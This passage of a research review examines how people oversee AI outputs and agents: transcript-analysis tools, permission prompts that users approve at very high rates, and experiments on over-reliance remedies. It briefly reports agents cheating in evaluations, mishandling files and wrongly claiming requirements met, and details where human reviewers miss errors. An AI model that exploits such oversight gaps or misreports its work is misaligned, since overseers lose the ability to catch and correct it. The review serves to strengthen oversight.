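Chance variation in small samples helps explain why people found so many false differences. If two models each mention machinery in 30% of their stories, and a reader compares ten stories from each, the number that mention machinery will differ by three or more about 22% of the time. A reader who considers 20 features that are each this common in both models should expect about four of them to look different. With 100 stories per model, a gap of 30 percentage points would almost never arise by chance, but few people will read 200 stories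 carefully. Counting the suspected feature in a fresh batch takes less work.

Hedderich and colleagues suggest telling users when no other significant differences exist. But Premise misses some real differences, especially rare ones, so this message might lead users to stop looking for them.

The gain in true differences found is also less impressive because the researchers showed only patterns that pointed to the real difference, and a box that names maize and beans nearly gives away the answer. No participant saw a misleading pattern, so the study can't show whether people would reject one or invent an explanation for it.

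### Side-by-side scores and reasons

*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Wexler and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool for comparing two models' answers to the same prompts. A third model judges each pair, often several times, and gives a reason. Scores range from 1.5 (model A is much better) to −1.5 (model B is much better). Model A wins if its average score is above 0.3 and loses if it is below −0.3. The tool charts the results by type of prompt, so a developer can see, for example, that a new model is better at coding but worse at writing emails.

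To summarise the reasons, another model reads a sample of them and proposes labels, such as "is more concise". Software converts each reason and label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then matches reasons to labels with similar numbers. The developer sees how often each label applies to the reasons for preferring each model. The tool also counts phrases of up to seven words. In one example, "Here's an example" appeared 150 times in one model's answers and three times in the other's.

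The phrase counts come directly from the answers, but the scores and reasons are a model's judgements. If the judging model tends to give long answers higher scores, the charts will show a clear advantage for the model that writes longer answers, along with plausible reasons for it. One user guarded against this by hiding the scores and predicting them from the answers.

Kahng and colleagues watched six Google employees use the tool on their own evaluations. The employees formed and explored hypotheses about their models, but nobody measured whether their conclusions were right. The tool attracted over 400 users in three months, which shows that developers wanted it but gives little evidence about whether it made their conclusions more accurate.

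### People change their standards as they read

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. A model suggests criteria, such as a word limit, and the developer edits them. The model then writes several versions of each check, either as code or as instructions for a judging model. Meanwhile, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those marks.

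The researchers tested the checks on outputs they had graded themselves. On summaries of medical calls, the checks wrongly failed about 6 of 57 good outputs and caught 9 of 27 bad ones, so a developer who relied on them alone would miss most of the bad summaries. On product descriptions, they caught about 36 of 49 bad outputs but failed about 20 of 51 good ones.

Nine practitioners also tried EvalGen on a task that involved picking out well-known names from tweets. When asked whether the checks matched their own grades, they gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8. This part of the study measured satisfaction and had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show whether EvalGen makes people better evaluators.

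The most useful finding from Shankar and colleagues' study was that people's criteria changed as they graded, which they call criteria drift. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and reinterpreted existing criteria. Two first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were. One marked some outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another said of a rule about hashtags, "I think it's hard to know until you see it".

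Drift in grading standards can be an improvement, because nobody can list every fault in advance. But evaluators may also lower their standards to fit whatever the model produces. Either way, drift can create a false pattern. If someone grades 200 outputs from the old model and then 200 from the new one, and relaxes a rule halfway through, the new model will look better. Mixing the two sets and hiding which model wrote each output would prevent this. Regrading the early outputs would show how far the standard had moved.

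### Searching long agent records

Agents make the reading problem much worse. A single transcript, the record of an agent's work, can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*. 200,000 tokens is about 150,000 words, which would take ten hours to read at an ordinary speed.

*Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses a language model to do most of this reading. As Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains, the user asks a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. The model answers it separately for each transcript, and a second step groups the answers by cause. For a vaguer behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Docent helps turn the description into detailed rules. The model can then apply the same rules to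 every transcript, which limits drift in its judgements but also repeats any flaw in the rules.

Some of Docent's findings are easy to verify. It revealed that GPT-4o was failing some tasks in the InterCode test because software packages were missing. Transluce reports that adding the packages raised the share of tasks solved from 68.6% to 78%. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also used AI tools of this kind to find and fix cheating in its own tests of agents, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

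The organisations chose to publish these successes. No controlled study appears to have tested whether people using Docent find more real patterns, or report fewer false ones, than people without it. When the behaviour is rare, most flags may be false, as with the early computer marks on mammograms. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain cheating, and the model flags 90 of those along with 2% of the honest ones, only 31% of the flagged transcripts contain cheating, so somebody still has to read them.

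### Understanding a record and judging the result

Several 2026 experiments tested displays of agent records with human participants. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, turned a coding agent's log into a branching diagram and asked 20 people what had happened or why something had failed. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, asked eight people to look up facts in agent records, such as how long a step took. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 people the harder task of deciding whether an agent's final answer was correct.

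| Study | Task | Accuracy with existing display | Accuracy with new display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Say what happened or why | 76% | 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Look up facts in the record | 80% | 93% |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Judge whether the answer is right | 73% | 77% |

The new displays in the first two studies also cut the average time per question, from 100 to 44 seconds and from 145 to 90 seconds respectively. Both teams wrote their own questions, and part of Zhao and colleagues' gain in accuracy comes from one very low score with the old display. Even so, these displays probably help people find out what an agent did.

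Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display for judging whether an agent was right. It listed the requirements of the task, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked it to the relevant step. It also listed the agent's assumptions. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with both this display and the comparison display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more of the right ones. People who found an error took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the other. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the other.

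The ticks may explain this, because the researchers filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green tick. In an earlier round with other designs, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A clear summary makes a process look reasonable even if one step contains a bad guess. In a round before that, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's child ticket price in six runs and estimated it. Only three of the six users noticed.

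All three of these experiments used one record at a time. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) comes closer to testing how people search many records, because its five participants answered questions about sets of 25. With an existing command-line viewer, they got 2 of their 25 answers right. Everyone used the new viewer second, so practice would have improved their results with it.

### Approving one action at a time

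Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, so the overseer sees only a small part of a long task at a time. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users let the agent approve everything automatically about 20% of the time when they are new and over 40% of the time by 750 sessions.

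If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, though those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. People may also be more careful with their own files than the testers were in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them.

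Reports from real use suggest that the problem also occurs outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and counts user review as a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative, with some overlap. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

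Reading the finished code carefully doesn't solve this, because a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

People push back more often when they see more of the task at once. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. That may be because a plan shows where a series of actions is heading, or because people have stronger preferences about plans. Anthropic's experiment put the dangerous command only in a permission prompt, so it can't show whether more testers would have caught it in a plan.

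## Which designs reduce over-reliance, and at what cost?

Researchers have two main explanations for why people accept AI mistakes they could have caught. One is that people skip checking because it doesn't seem worth the effort. The other is anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their judgement towards it, even if they then try to think the question through.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If people over-rely on AI because checking its answers takes effort, they should accept fewer of its mistakes when checking gets easier or when a right answer pays more. If they over-rely because they anchor on the AI's answer, the order of events should matter most, and they should do better when they settle on their own answer before seeing the AI's.

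*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the effort explanation in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and an AI system suggested one. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In the largest mazes, which are slow to solve but quick to check with a highlighted route, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they saw one. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") instead removed the benefit.

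Higher pay for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. In one experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions when they earned 50 cents.

These results support the effort explanation but don't rule out anchoring, because everyone saw the AI's suggestion from the start. The AI's explanations were also unusually helpful because every wrong answer had a visible fault. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion, but there would be little need for a person to check a system that could mark its own mistakes this reliably.

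### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think for themselves. For each pictured meal, the 199 participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75% of meals.

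Some people saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score. In the forcing designs, people either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. A further group had no AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so this table combines them:

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
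|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

(The middle row is a rough calculation from the other two.)

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained, since people with no AI did far better on the meals where the AI was wrong. The designs also seem to have made people follow good advice less often, which would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. At these rates, the designs would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right more than about four-fifths of the time.

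Buçinca and colleagues also measured how much participants enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised success at finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy it and from 9% to 26% among those who don't. On the harder test of also choosing the best replacement, only the people who enjoy effortful thinking improved significantly, from 2% to 11%. The designs may therefore be least helpful to people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who most need encouragement to do it.

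People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also gave them slightly lower ratings for trust and for willingness to use the system frequently, but these differences were not significant. Of these measures, only complexity supports the paper's statement that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

Answering first is the most direct remedy for anchoring, but it also gives people less reason to avoid the effort of thinking, because they have already done some of it. Its success in the meal experiment therefore fits both explanations. It does not work reliably. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear benefit from it in predicting re-arrest, and in the next three experiments, many people switched from right answers to wrong ones even though everyone answered first.

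### When scepticism is the only thing that changes

A remedy can reduce over-reliance simply by making people reject more of everything. In this invented example, an overseer judges 100 AI outputs, 80 of them right and 20 wrong, before and after the company adds a stern warning:

| | Output is right | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts it | 72 → 55 | 14 → 8 |
| Overseer rejects it | 8 → 25 | 6 → 12 |

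The overseer now catches 12 of the 20 errors instead of six, but also rejects 17 more correct outputs, so the number of correct judgements falls from 78 to 67. The warning would look like a success in a study that counted only accepted errors. Sensitivity (d′) is about 0.75 both before and after, so the overseer is no better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The warning is still worth having if a missed error does more than about three times as much harm as a needless rejection.

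### Warnings and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three remedies for over-reliance on a language model. In their study, 400 people answered two law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that about half of it was good and half was bad.

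One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it. A third saw highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that never stated its answer. These are the results for the law questions where the person and the model disagreed at first:

| Advice | Followed helpful advice | Resisted unhelpful advice | d′ |
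|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 0.26 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 0.36 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 63% | 0.53 |

(The d′ values are rough calculations from the percentages, counting following the advice as acceptance.)

Highlighting and withholding the answer significantly increased resistance to unhelpful advice. People also seemed to follow helpful advice less, but that drop could be due to chance. None of the remedies significantly changed the accuracy of the final answers.

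Only the disclaimer significantly improved the researchers' measure of appropriate reliance, which is the share of helpful advice that people follow divided by the share of unhelpful advice that they follow. The measure is imperfect because people can score well by ignoring nearly all advice. Someone who follows 10% of helpful advice and 5% of unhelpful advice scores 2, which is higher than any group scored on the law questions.

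The evidence for the disclaimer is also weak. Its successful result had a p-value of 0.04 and came from one of 12 such comparisons across the two tasks. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar questions. Each person saw it only four times, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to ignore it.

Withholding the answer had a clearer drawback on the jar questions, where the advice left out the final calculation. The share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. Relative to the time they had spent on their first answer, people also spent nearly twice as long on this advice as others did on plain advice.

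Bo and colleagues also found that, on the law questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the model than after they made the right one. People's stated confidence after seeing advice may therefore be a poor guide to which answers to recheck.

### Working through the AI's steps

Another remedy makes people do the steps of a task themselves before they see the AI's conclusion. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* with 233 people who judged ten factual claims using passages from Wikipedia. An AI system had split each claim into three smaller ones, and its final advice was wrong on three of the ten.

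People first judged each claim without the AI's verdict, then saw the verdict and could change their minds. Averaging the published results for each claim gives these figures:

| What people did | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where it was wrong | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| The same, but also saw the AI's steps and their results | 86% | 24% | 67% |
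| Judged each step first, then saw the AI's steps and verdict | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| The same, and rated how useful each passage was | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Showing the AI's steps appears to have made people more likely to accept its mistakes. Making people work through the steps first removed that harm, but they were still no better at catching mistakes than people who saw only the verdict, and they were less accurate when the AI was right. He and colleagues call this workflow effective when the AI's advice is misleading, but that is true only in comparison with showing the steps alone. The study used only three misleading claims, so none of these differences is precisely estimated. On one claim the workflow raised accuracy from 9% to 26%, and on another it lowered accuracy from 33% to 15%.

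Rating the passages was meant to make people read them closely, but the group that rated them had the lowest accuracy and reported significantly more mental effort than any other group. People who judged the steps more accurately also did better on the whole claims, 70% against 58%. He et al. think that careful work on the steps makes the method succeed, but better fact-checkers would probably do better on both anyway.

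### Asking for a second opinion

Seeing advice from a second AI system could alert people that the first might be wrong. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 260 people advice from one, three or five AI systems, each right 70% of the time. People predicted incomes, reoffending or whether somebody would want a second date. With three systems instead of one, their accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on incomes and also rose on dating, but did not change significantly on reoffending. Five systems were no better than three.

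When three AI systems agreed about somebody's income, people usually followed them. Those who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 90% of the time if all three systems were right. Those who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time if all three were wrong. When one system disagreed with the other two, these figures were 46% and 60%, so people resisted a wrong majority far more often but also made much less use of a right one. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

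Some of that extra doubt was sensible, because a split among the systems suggests the case is hard. But it didn't make people better at choosing. When they initially disagreed with the majority about incomes, their final answers were right 51% of the time if the systems were split and 57% if they were unanimous. Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the disagreements at random, so harder cases may explain the difference. They also cite research in which simple averaging or voting usually beat people's own choices among several pieces of advice.

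One model can also generate arguments for and against an answer. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, these arguments helped most when people doubted that they could solve the problem, while the model's reasoning or a summary of it helped more when people knew the problem.

### Remedies for people who review AI output

Participants in most of these experiments were answering a question themselves. Overseers, who review finished work, often for hours, may respond differently to the same designs.

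In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review five AI-written plans for tasks such as summarising a news article, along with a draft based on each plan. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final opinion, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

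Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, which reduced over-reliance most without adding to mental effort. Over-reliance was significantly lower with these than with the what-if questions, but neither kind differed significantly from having no questions, so the case for adding any is weak. Users thought the what-if questions were more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design by its popularity.

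Jain and colleagues' raters over-relied on the AI's reasoning and verdicts despite warnings and a bonus for accuracy. Payment may have worked better in the maze tasks because each correct answer earned money and a line through a wall is easy to see. Jain and colleagues' raters had to get 80% of their answers right to earn the bonus, and no group averaged more than 73%, so many may have thought they couldn't earn it.

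Removing the AI's verdict, as Jain and colleagues' evidence-only aid did, looks more promising than warning people about it, at least for raters without much practice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, raters showed less sign of over-reliance with subtasks that hid the model's answers than with a shortlist. But where the AI was right, raters scored lower with the subtasks (35.8%) than without help (43.5%).

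### Training and planted errors

Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations should train people for oversight, but warn that oversight can introduce mistakes. Simple instructions were not enough in aviation. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which prompting doctors at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching them about common errors.

Experience reduces over-reliance somewhat. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time when they saw a wrong AI label, compared with 75.5% for members of the public. Feedback on individual judgements may help more. It helped people learn to recognise machine-written text, but a company can give it only when it knows the right answer.

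Planting known errors among the outputs can give raters more reason to check. Suppose a rater reviews 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and the company adds 50 planted errors. The share of errors rises from 2% to about 7%, and the rater has 5% more outputs to review. If effort is the main problem, this should make raters more careful, because each check is more likely to find an error. There is less reason to expect an improvement if the main problem is anchoring.

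Planted errors also give an estimate of how many real errors a rater misses. If the rater catches 30 of the 50 planted errors and 12 real ones, the catch rate is about 60%, which suggests around eight real errors got through. The estimate is only good if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The company must also remove the planted errors before anyone uses the outputs. Ghosh and colleagues planted errors to measure over-reliance and showed them to every participant, so their study can't establish whether planted errors keep people alert.

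### Where to add the friction

The most predictable drawback of slowing people down is the added time. A 30-second wait before each of 500 verdicts adds more than four hours to a rater's day, while waiting only before the riskiest 50 adds 25 minutes. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends this kind of selective friction at critical decision points.

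It is hard to know which cases are risky. A model's confidence helped identify some of them in fact-checking but not in deception tasks. Overseers may have useful ideas about which cases to check. The experts in Faas and colleagues' workshops found it frustrating to check every grade, and were happier when they looked for the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously, or concentrated on borderline cases.
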